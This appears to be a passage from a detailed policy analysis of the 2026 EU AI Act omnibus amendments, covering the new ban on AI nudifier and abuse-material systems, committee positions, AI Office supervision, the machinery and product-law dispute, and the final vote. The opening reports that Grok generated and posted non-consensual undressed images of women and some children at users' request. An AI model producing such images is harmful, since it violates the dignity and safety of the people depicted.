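The demand for a ban grew out of a scandal over Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI offers on the social network X. From late December 2025, users publicly asked Grok to undress people in ordinary photographs, mostly women but in some cases children. Grok posted the resulting images. The Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act in January. McNamara was already raising the possibility of a ban when he became rapporteur that month.

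EU law already required member states to criminalise publishing manipulated intimate images, but this targets the person who publishes them. It was unclear whether the AI Act prohibited the tools used to make them. The culture and education committee (CULT) made this point in its opinion and blamed the Commission for part of the delay. Article 112 of the Act requires the Commission to assess every year whether the list of prohibited practices needs changing and to report to Parliament and the Council. CULT said the Commission had "failed to meet the deadline" for the previous assessment.

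The best answer to the objection that a new prohibition did not belong in a simplification law is that the Act itself provided for regular changes to its list of prohibited practices. Adding to the list therefore reopened the Act less than removing duties that had just begun to apply. The criticism of the Commission faded as the file advanced. JURI mentioned the yearly review but not the missed deadline, and IMCO and LIBE noted only that the list was "to be kept under review".

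The committees disagreed about how far the ban should reach. CULT and JURI wanted to prohibit systems that "can" produce the images. Taken literally, this would have covered almost any capable image generator, including one whose provider had done everything possible to prevent abuse. IMCO and LIBE referred to a system that "generates" realistic sexual or intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. They exempted providers and deployers with "effective safety measures" and stated that developers could continue to build the underlying capabilities.

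The final law replaces that exemption with a more precise test. A provider may not put a system on the market in either of these cases:

- producing such material is the system's intended purpose;
- the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, obtainable without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse.

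A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose of making the material. Suppose a company sells a general photo editor with good safety filters, and a marketing agency gets around them to make a fake nude of a colleague without consent. The agency is in breach, but the company is not if it responds to misuse it observes or hears about. In Parliament's announcement of the June vote, McNamara called the result "an outright ban on AI nudification apps". This is accurate for apps made to produce such images, but for general image generators the law is closer to a duty to install safeguards.

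Providers and victims may dispute how effective those safeguards must be, because the article is stricter than the recital. The article requires them to "reliably prevent" the material. The recital accepts measures that match the state of the art and "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material, and it allows for differences in how providers release their systems, including as open source.

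The ban also has gaps. It covers images of intimate parts and sexually explicit activity, but a recital excludes realistic, partly nude pictures that do not show intimate parts. Many of the Grok requests were for pictures of women in bikinis, which the ban would probably not cover. The European Parliament's summary of the March mandate includes systems that "undress" a person as a separate case, but the final article does not. The ban on use applies to deployers, whom the Act defines as professional users, so it does not cover a pupil who uses an app at home to undress a classmate in a photograph. The Act can apply to the app's provider, but any case against the pupil depends on other law.

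In a recital, the lawmakers accept that the ban interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. They consider the interference proportionate because the ban covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, exempts material made with the person's explicit consent and requires only reasonable safeguards in general tools. The ban does not cover cartoons, non-realistic art or medical images made with consent. In an emergency, doctors may also use medical images of a patient who cannot consent.

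The negotiators extended the ban to audio and added a separate ban on child sexual abuse material. JURI had proposed one in February, but IMCO and LIBE had left it out of the mandate. Providers face the same safeguards test, but consent is irrelevant and the child need not be a real person. National law can still allow the police to create such material for an investigation, or testers to check whether a system's safeguards work.

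Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the start date for both prohibitions. The Act's other bans took effect in February 2025. A breach carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Small firms face a lower ceiling.

### What the culture and legal affairs committees wanted

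CULT and JURI both wanted to keep registration and ban nudifier systems, and both rejected any extra time for marking AI-generated content, but they disagreed on most other points.

CULT came close to rejecting the Commission's proposal. It kept the original literacy duty and deleted the postponement of the high-risk rules, which would have left the 2026 and 2027 dates in place. It adopted this opinion on 5 March by 18 votes to none, with three abstentions. Six EPP members voted in favour. Its amendment on children's data was less carefully drafted. It prohibited anyone from collecting, processing or using such data in "any other way", which might have prevented a school from checking whether its software was biased against some of its pupils.

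JURI accepted the delay, but its text would have required every high-risk system already on the market to comply by 31 August 2029, ending the open-ended exemption for systems with an unchanged design. JURI also wanted to require the Commission to adopt common specifications by 2 December 2027, so that firms would have something to follow if the standards were still missing.

Other JURI amendments loosened the Act more than the Commission had proposed. One gave micro-enterprises another 24 months. Another let providers claim the Article 6(3) exemption by ensuring "meaningful human intervention or review". Since the Act requires human oversight of every high-risk system, a provider could have used this standard safeguard to avoid the other duties. The opinion was also inconsistent. One recital stated that the omnibus would not alter the Act's scope, classification or timelines, but JURI's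 amendments altered all three. The opinion kept the duty to register but left in place the Commission's deletion of the list of what to enter. On literacy, a recital called for keeping some obligation for firms, but the article imposed none.

IMCO and LIBE adopted neither CULT's refusal to postpone nor JURI's 2029 deadline, so the votes in the smaller committees are weak evidence of what Parliament as a whole would have defended. Krzysztof Śmiszek, a Polish social democrat, voted for all three committee texts, although one rejected the delay and the other two accepted it.

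### Wider powers for the AI Office

The Commission also wanted only its AI Office, not national authorities, to supervise AI systems that run on their provider's own general-purpose model and those inside very large online platforms or search engines. Central supervision avoids conflicting decisions about the same product, but nobody else can act if the Commission chooses not to.

Parliament's mandate removed the word "exclusively" and would have let the authority in the provider's home country act if the Commission had not opened proceedings against a very large platform or search engine. It also removed critical infrastructure from the AI Office's remit and required the office to coordinate with data protection authorities. But it extended the remit to cases in which the model and the system come from different companies in the same group.

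The final law keeps that extension and makes the AI Office's authority exclusive again, except where a specialised sectoral authority is in charge. According to the European Parliament's summary, the office can also carry out remote and on-site inspections. Its authority covers providers and deployers within the same group. Other deployers remain under national supervision, and the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees AI used by EU institutions. National authorities can no longer intervene themselves, but they can ask the office to act, and it must reply within four months that it intends to do so or explain why it refuses. JURI had proposed a similar right of referral without a fixed deadline. Grok, the system that prompted the new ban, is part of X, a very large online platform, so the AI Office will enforce the ban against it.

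## AI in regulated products, the failed talks and the final deal

Parliament wanted bigger changes to the Act's rules on AI in regulated products than the Commission did. The Commission's proposal left both lists of product laws in Annex I as they were. Parliament's mandate would have abolished Section A and moved all its laws to Section B. The Council refused, and the dispute put the whole postponement at risk until a compromise moved only the machinery law.

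### Section A and Section B

A manufacturer whose Section A product contains high-risk AI has to satisfy both the product law and the AI Act. Under Article 43(3), the provider follows the assessment procedure in the product law, and the AI Act's requirements become part of it. One notified body can check everything if an authority has confirmed that it also meets the AI Act's conditions for such bodies. Article 8(2) lets the provider add the AI tests and documents to those it already prepares.

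Article 2(2) exempts Section B products from most of the AI Act. In the version now in force, the only provisions that apply directly are Article 6(1), which classifies the system as high-risk, Article 60a, which allows real-world testing, and Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other EU laws. The provisions on sandboxes also apply once the product law contains the high-risk requirements.

A safety system in a car can therefore be high-risk without its manufacturer having any duties under the AI Act's high-risk chapter. The duties depend on when and how the EU writes the requirements into car law. In civil aviation, for example, the Commission must take the requirements "into account" when it adopts detailed rules, which gives it more discretion than if they applied directly.

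### What Parliament voted for

In the European Parliament's report, Amendment 81 deleted Section A and Amendment 82 added the laws listed there to Section B. Those laws cover machinery, toys, recreational craft, lifts, equipment for explosive atmospheres, radio equipment, pressure equipment, cableways, personal protective equipment, gas appliances, medical devices and in vitro diagnostics.

Amendment 75 was meant to carry the AI requirements across. It inserted nearly identical clauses into each of the twelve product laws, with three effects:

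- the Commission could adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, to update the law's safety requirements, including for new technologies;
- the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems (Chapter III, Section 2) would count as safety requirements under the product law;
- the Commission could not go beyond the AI Act's requirements when it made rules for high-risk AI.

This would have changed the legal route for regulating the systems rather than simply exempting them. They would have stayed high-risk, and the second clause would have made the high-risk requirements, including risk management, data quality and human oversight, part of each product law.

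But the route had gaps. Chapter III, Section 2 contains the requirements for the system itself. The provider's duty to run a quality management system, the deployer's duty to put competent people in charge of oversight, and the rules on reporting serious incidents are elsewhere in the Act. Some product laws have similar duties of their own, but the amendment didn't require them to. The Commission would also have had the power to adopt detailed rules, but no deadline for doing so. Five of the twelve laws are directives, which normally take effect only through national legislation.

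### The case for a single set of rules

Six days before the committee vote, 48 business associations appealed to Parliament and the Council in the *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026) from DIGITALEUROPE, which represents digital industries. The other signatories included the German industry federation BDI, Orgalim and MedTech Europe. Car makers and the rail industry also signed, although their products were already in Section B. The associations complained of a "double or even triple layer of regulation" and asked for the move to Section B that Parliament then adopted.

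They cited a Commission estimate that a small or medium-sized firm developing a high-risk system could pay up to €319,000 initially and up to €150,000 a year after that. A German study that also counted staff and certification put the initial cost at €600,000. These figures are a poor measure of duplication because they include the whole cost of meeting the AI Act's requirements. The industry maintained that those requirements would remain, so the move could save only part of that cost.

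The associations answered their critics in DIGITALEUROPE's *Q&A* (2026), published on 9 April. The *Q&A* overstates the problem when it describes two assessments that "cannot be merged into one", since it later concedes that Article 43(3) allows one notified body to cover both laws. Its practical complaints are more convincing. Only about 20 of the 44 notified bodies for medical devices planned to seek approval under the AI Act. Where a product law lets manufacturers assess their own products by following harmonised standards, they can keep doing so only if standards also exist for the AI requirements. Otherwise, they have to pay for an outside assessment.

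The two laws also use different concepts, so an update to a medical device might be a "substantial modification" under the AI Act but not a "significant change" under the Medical Devices Regulation, or the reverse. DIGITALEUROPE also argues that the AI Act requires manufacturers to reduce risk as far as technically feasible, while medical law accepts a risk that the clinical benefit justifies. However, the AI Act does accept residual risk that the provider can judge acceptable, so the conflict is smaller than it looks.

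In Parliament, the EPP led the push for the move. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, backed lighter rules for industrial AI, and Berlin proposed giving product laws precedence over the AI Act where they overlap. According to DIGITALEUROPE, which had a stake in the outcome, the economy ministries of France, Italy, Spain, Sweden, Finland and Poland were open to the move or something similar.

The industry could also cite a precedent against the Commission, which opposed the move in the talks. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) notes that the Commission's health package of December 2025 had proposed moving medical devices and in vitro diagnostics to Section B. The Commission could still object to moving all twelve laws, but it could hardly object to the move in principle.

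### The case against

On 11 March, before the committees voted, MLex's *Safety bodies, experts warn against softening EU AI Act's overlap* (2026) reported that AI safety organisations and experts, some of whom were helping to write the Act's standards, had warned against the plan.

On 8 April, 32 organisations of consumers, doctors, hospitals, digital-rights campaigners and product testers made the broadest appeal, in the *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) from the European Hospital and Healthcare Federation (HOPE). They feared that the negotiators would end up "reopening core elements" of the Act, and were particularly concerned about Parliament's deletion of Section A. They thought the deletion would create a loophole, and that closing it would mean amending around twelve laws, which would leave companies with more complicated rules than before.

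The signatories' main example was medical devices, where AI can influence a diagnosis or a choice of treatment. They cited an acknowledgement in official guidance that the existing medical rules do not explicitly address AI-specific risks. A device can pass a clinical evaluation and still perform worse on patients who were rare in its training data. The AI Act's rules on data quality and bias address that problem directly.

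The signatories went too far when they wrote that toys would lose their high-risk classification, because Article 6(1) also applies to Section B. Their point about the loss of direct application was better supported. TÜV AI.Lab, a German testing organisation, had found that eleven of the twelve product laws contained no requirements specific to AI. The TIC Council, which represents testing and certification companies, expected a regulatory vacuum of five to ten years. The German trade union confederation DGB worried about people who work alongside machines.

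DIGITALEUROPE replied that the critics' estimate of the delay seemed to assume twelve new laws, and that delegated acts are much faster. The clause making the AI requirements part of each product law weakens that estimate further. But DIGITALEUROPE's claim that "all high-risk obligations remain" was wrong, since Parliament's text carried over only the technical requirements. Both sides had a commercial interest, as manufacturers wanted fewer assessments and the testing companies that signed the April letter earn money from them.

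Even Parliament's negotiators disagreed. McNamara accepted that overlapping rules could be hard to manage but warned that moving AI governance into product laws could be "deregulatory rather than simplifying". Benifei said that a complete shift would split the Act into "twelve separate compliance logics" and wanted to look for alternatives with the Council.

### The talks of 28 April

The second and last scheduled political trilogue began on 28 April and ended without agreement after about twelve hours. Bracy's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* cites a report that the talks broke down at around two in the morning over the move from Section A to Section B. The negotiators had already agreed on the new dates for the high-risk rules and on a ban on nudifier systems.

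Kokalari blamed the Council and said it had to show that it was "serious about cutting bureaucracy". Van Sparrentak, for the Greens, called the deadlock a "German EPP coup together with the far right". But she and most Greens had voted in committee for the report containing the amendments, and those votes helped give Kokalari the "strong mandate" she now cited.

If the talks had failed for good, providers of hiring, credit and education systems would have faced the high-risk rules on 2 August, though many had planned for the delay. The agreement, the formal votes and publication all had to happen within weeks to prevent this, as The Next Web's *EU and Parliament fail to agree on AI Act changes* (2026) points out.

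These providers had the most urgent deadline, but they were waiting for Parliament and the Council to settle a dispute about other companies' products. Those products fell under Annex I, and the original Act gave their manufacturers until August 2027 to comply.

In February, DIGITALEUROPE had complained of an "adopt now or lose the delay" dynamic, and in March the 48 associations had asked for a separate law that would only postpone the deadlines. Parliament had done this for the EU's sustainability reporting rules in April 2025, approving a delay two days after agreeing to an urgent procedure. The AI Act delay stayed in the same text as the other changes, so each side could use the deadline to put pressure on the other.

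The uncertainty also affected the standards. In *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, Casovan quotes Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the European work on AI standards. He hoped for no structural changes to the high-risk rules, because such changes would "invalidate some of the foundations" of several years' work. Parliament's remedy for duplication could therefore have delayed the standards, and their absence had been the reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

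### The deal of 7 May

The negotiators reached agreement in the early hours of 7 May, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). The deal moved machinery to Section B and kept the other eleven laws in Section A, as the legal affairs committee had wanted.

The Commission must adopt delegated acts that add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028, the day the high-risk rules begin for other products. The acts must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents, and must ensure a level of protection "consistent with" the AI Act. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

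These safeguards are stronger than Parliament's because the Commission must act by a deadline and the list of requirements is longer. They are weaker because they have no fallback. Parliament's mandate would have made the technical requirements part of machinery law even if the Commission did nothing. Under the final text, machinery could be left without the new AI requirements if the Commission is late or if Parliament or the Council blocks its act. The AI Act's duties for deployers do not carry over either, although human oversight on the factory floor was close to the DGB's concern.

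For overlaps in other sectors, a new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit specific AI Act duties for Section A products where the product law already gives equivalent or better protection and overall protection does not fall. The Commission must adopt the delegated acts for this by 2 August 2027, a year before the rules start, and either Parliament or the Council can block them. By 1 August 2027 it must also publish guidelines on combining the AI Act with product law.

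This mechanism is narrower than Parliament's mandate because the Commission has to justify each limitation, but it could still give manufacturers considerable relief. The regulation's recitals show that the underlying argument remained unsettled. One describes the AI Act as complementing the product laws "without duplicating them", while another justifies the new mechanism by the need to reduce duplication.

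The lawmakers also tried to ease the shortage of assessors. According to a recital, notified bodies already approved under a Section A law can, under certain conditions, assess high-risk AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the rules for these products begin, so it mainly helps manufacturers who prepare early.

An AI component makes a product subject to the high-risk rules only if it is a "safety component". The definition covers a component that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The final law adds that a component fulfils a safety function only where its "intended purpose" is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. The recital excludes functions that solely assist users, optimise performance, automate a task or add convenience.

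In a lift, software that keeps the doors from closing on a passenger has a safety function, but software that groups passengers by floor to shorten the wait does not. Providers determine the intended purpose, so the change leaves them some room to describe a function as mere convenience. But the definition still covers any component that endangers people when it malfunctions, regardless of how the provider describes it.

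### A robot and a scanner

Suppose one company makes an industrial robot with an AI vision system that stops the arm when a worker comes close. Another makes software that marks suspected tumours on CT scans, and this software is itself a medical device. Assume that both products are new and that product law requires an independent assessment of each.

| Version | Industrial robot | Imaging software |
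|---|---|---|
| Original Act | Section A: machinery law, plus the AI Act from 2 August 2027 | Section A: medical device law, plus the AI Act from 2 August 2027 |
| Parliament's mandate | Section B: machinery law, which would include the AI Act's technical requirements | Section B: medical device law, which would include the AI Act's technical requirements |
| Final law | Section B: machinery law, with AI requirements that the Commission must add by 2 August 2028 | Section A: medical device law, plus the AI Act from 2 August 2028, except for duties the Commission limits |

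The robot maker gets most of what industry wanted. Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that, in principle, it no longer needs a separate AI Act assessment for the vision system as well as one for the whole machine. But the AI requirements it must meet do not exist yet, and it will have to design to the AI Act's standards in the meantime.

The software company gains a year but still has to follow both laws. If the Commission finds that medical device law already covers risk management equally well, it can limit the AI Act's duty on it. That would be harder for bias in training data if medical device law does not explicitly address AI risks, as the guidance cited by the hospitals and doctors indicates. The new definition of a safety component does not affect the company, because its software is itself the regulated product.

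### The vote of 16 June

When Parliament approved the deal, 174 members abstained. McNamara called the machinery change "limited" and said the law preserved the Act's architecture. Kokalari told members that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act" and welcomed the end of duplicate rules for machinery.

The ECR gave the clearest explanation for any of the abstentions. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that Müller announced the group's abstention the day before the vote. He said the regulation did too little to simplify the rules and support AI development. The ECR has roughly 80 members, so more than half of the abstentions must have come from outside the group.

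All ten Patriots for Europe members who voted on the committee report in March had backed it, but the group now tabled a motion to reject the agreement. The motion failed. Agence Europe's *European Parliament to vote on Tuesday on simplifying EU rules* reports that the ECR proposed amendments to Article 2, which defines the Act's scope. *AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports that the Patriots refused to support the final compromise. The group has about 85 members, and only 57 MEPs in the whole chamber voted against, so if none of its members voted in favour, some must have abstained or stayed away.

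The Greens and The Left attacked the deal for the opposite reason, saying that the EU had "yielded to blackmail" and hadn't needed to reopen the AI Act, though they welcomed the ban on nudifier systems. Their criticism doesn't show that they abstained, and most of The Left's members had voted against the committee report in March.

Two of the groups that had carried the text also saw dissent. According to Szczepanski, the French members of Renew and the French Socialists largely abstained. Renew as a group thought the simplification was too modest, as did the Patriots and ESN, but that doesn't establish why its French members abstained on a deal that a Renew rapporteur had negotiated.
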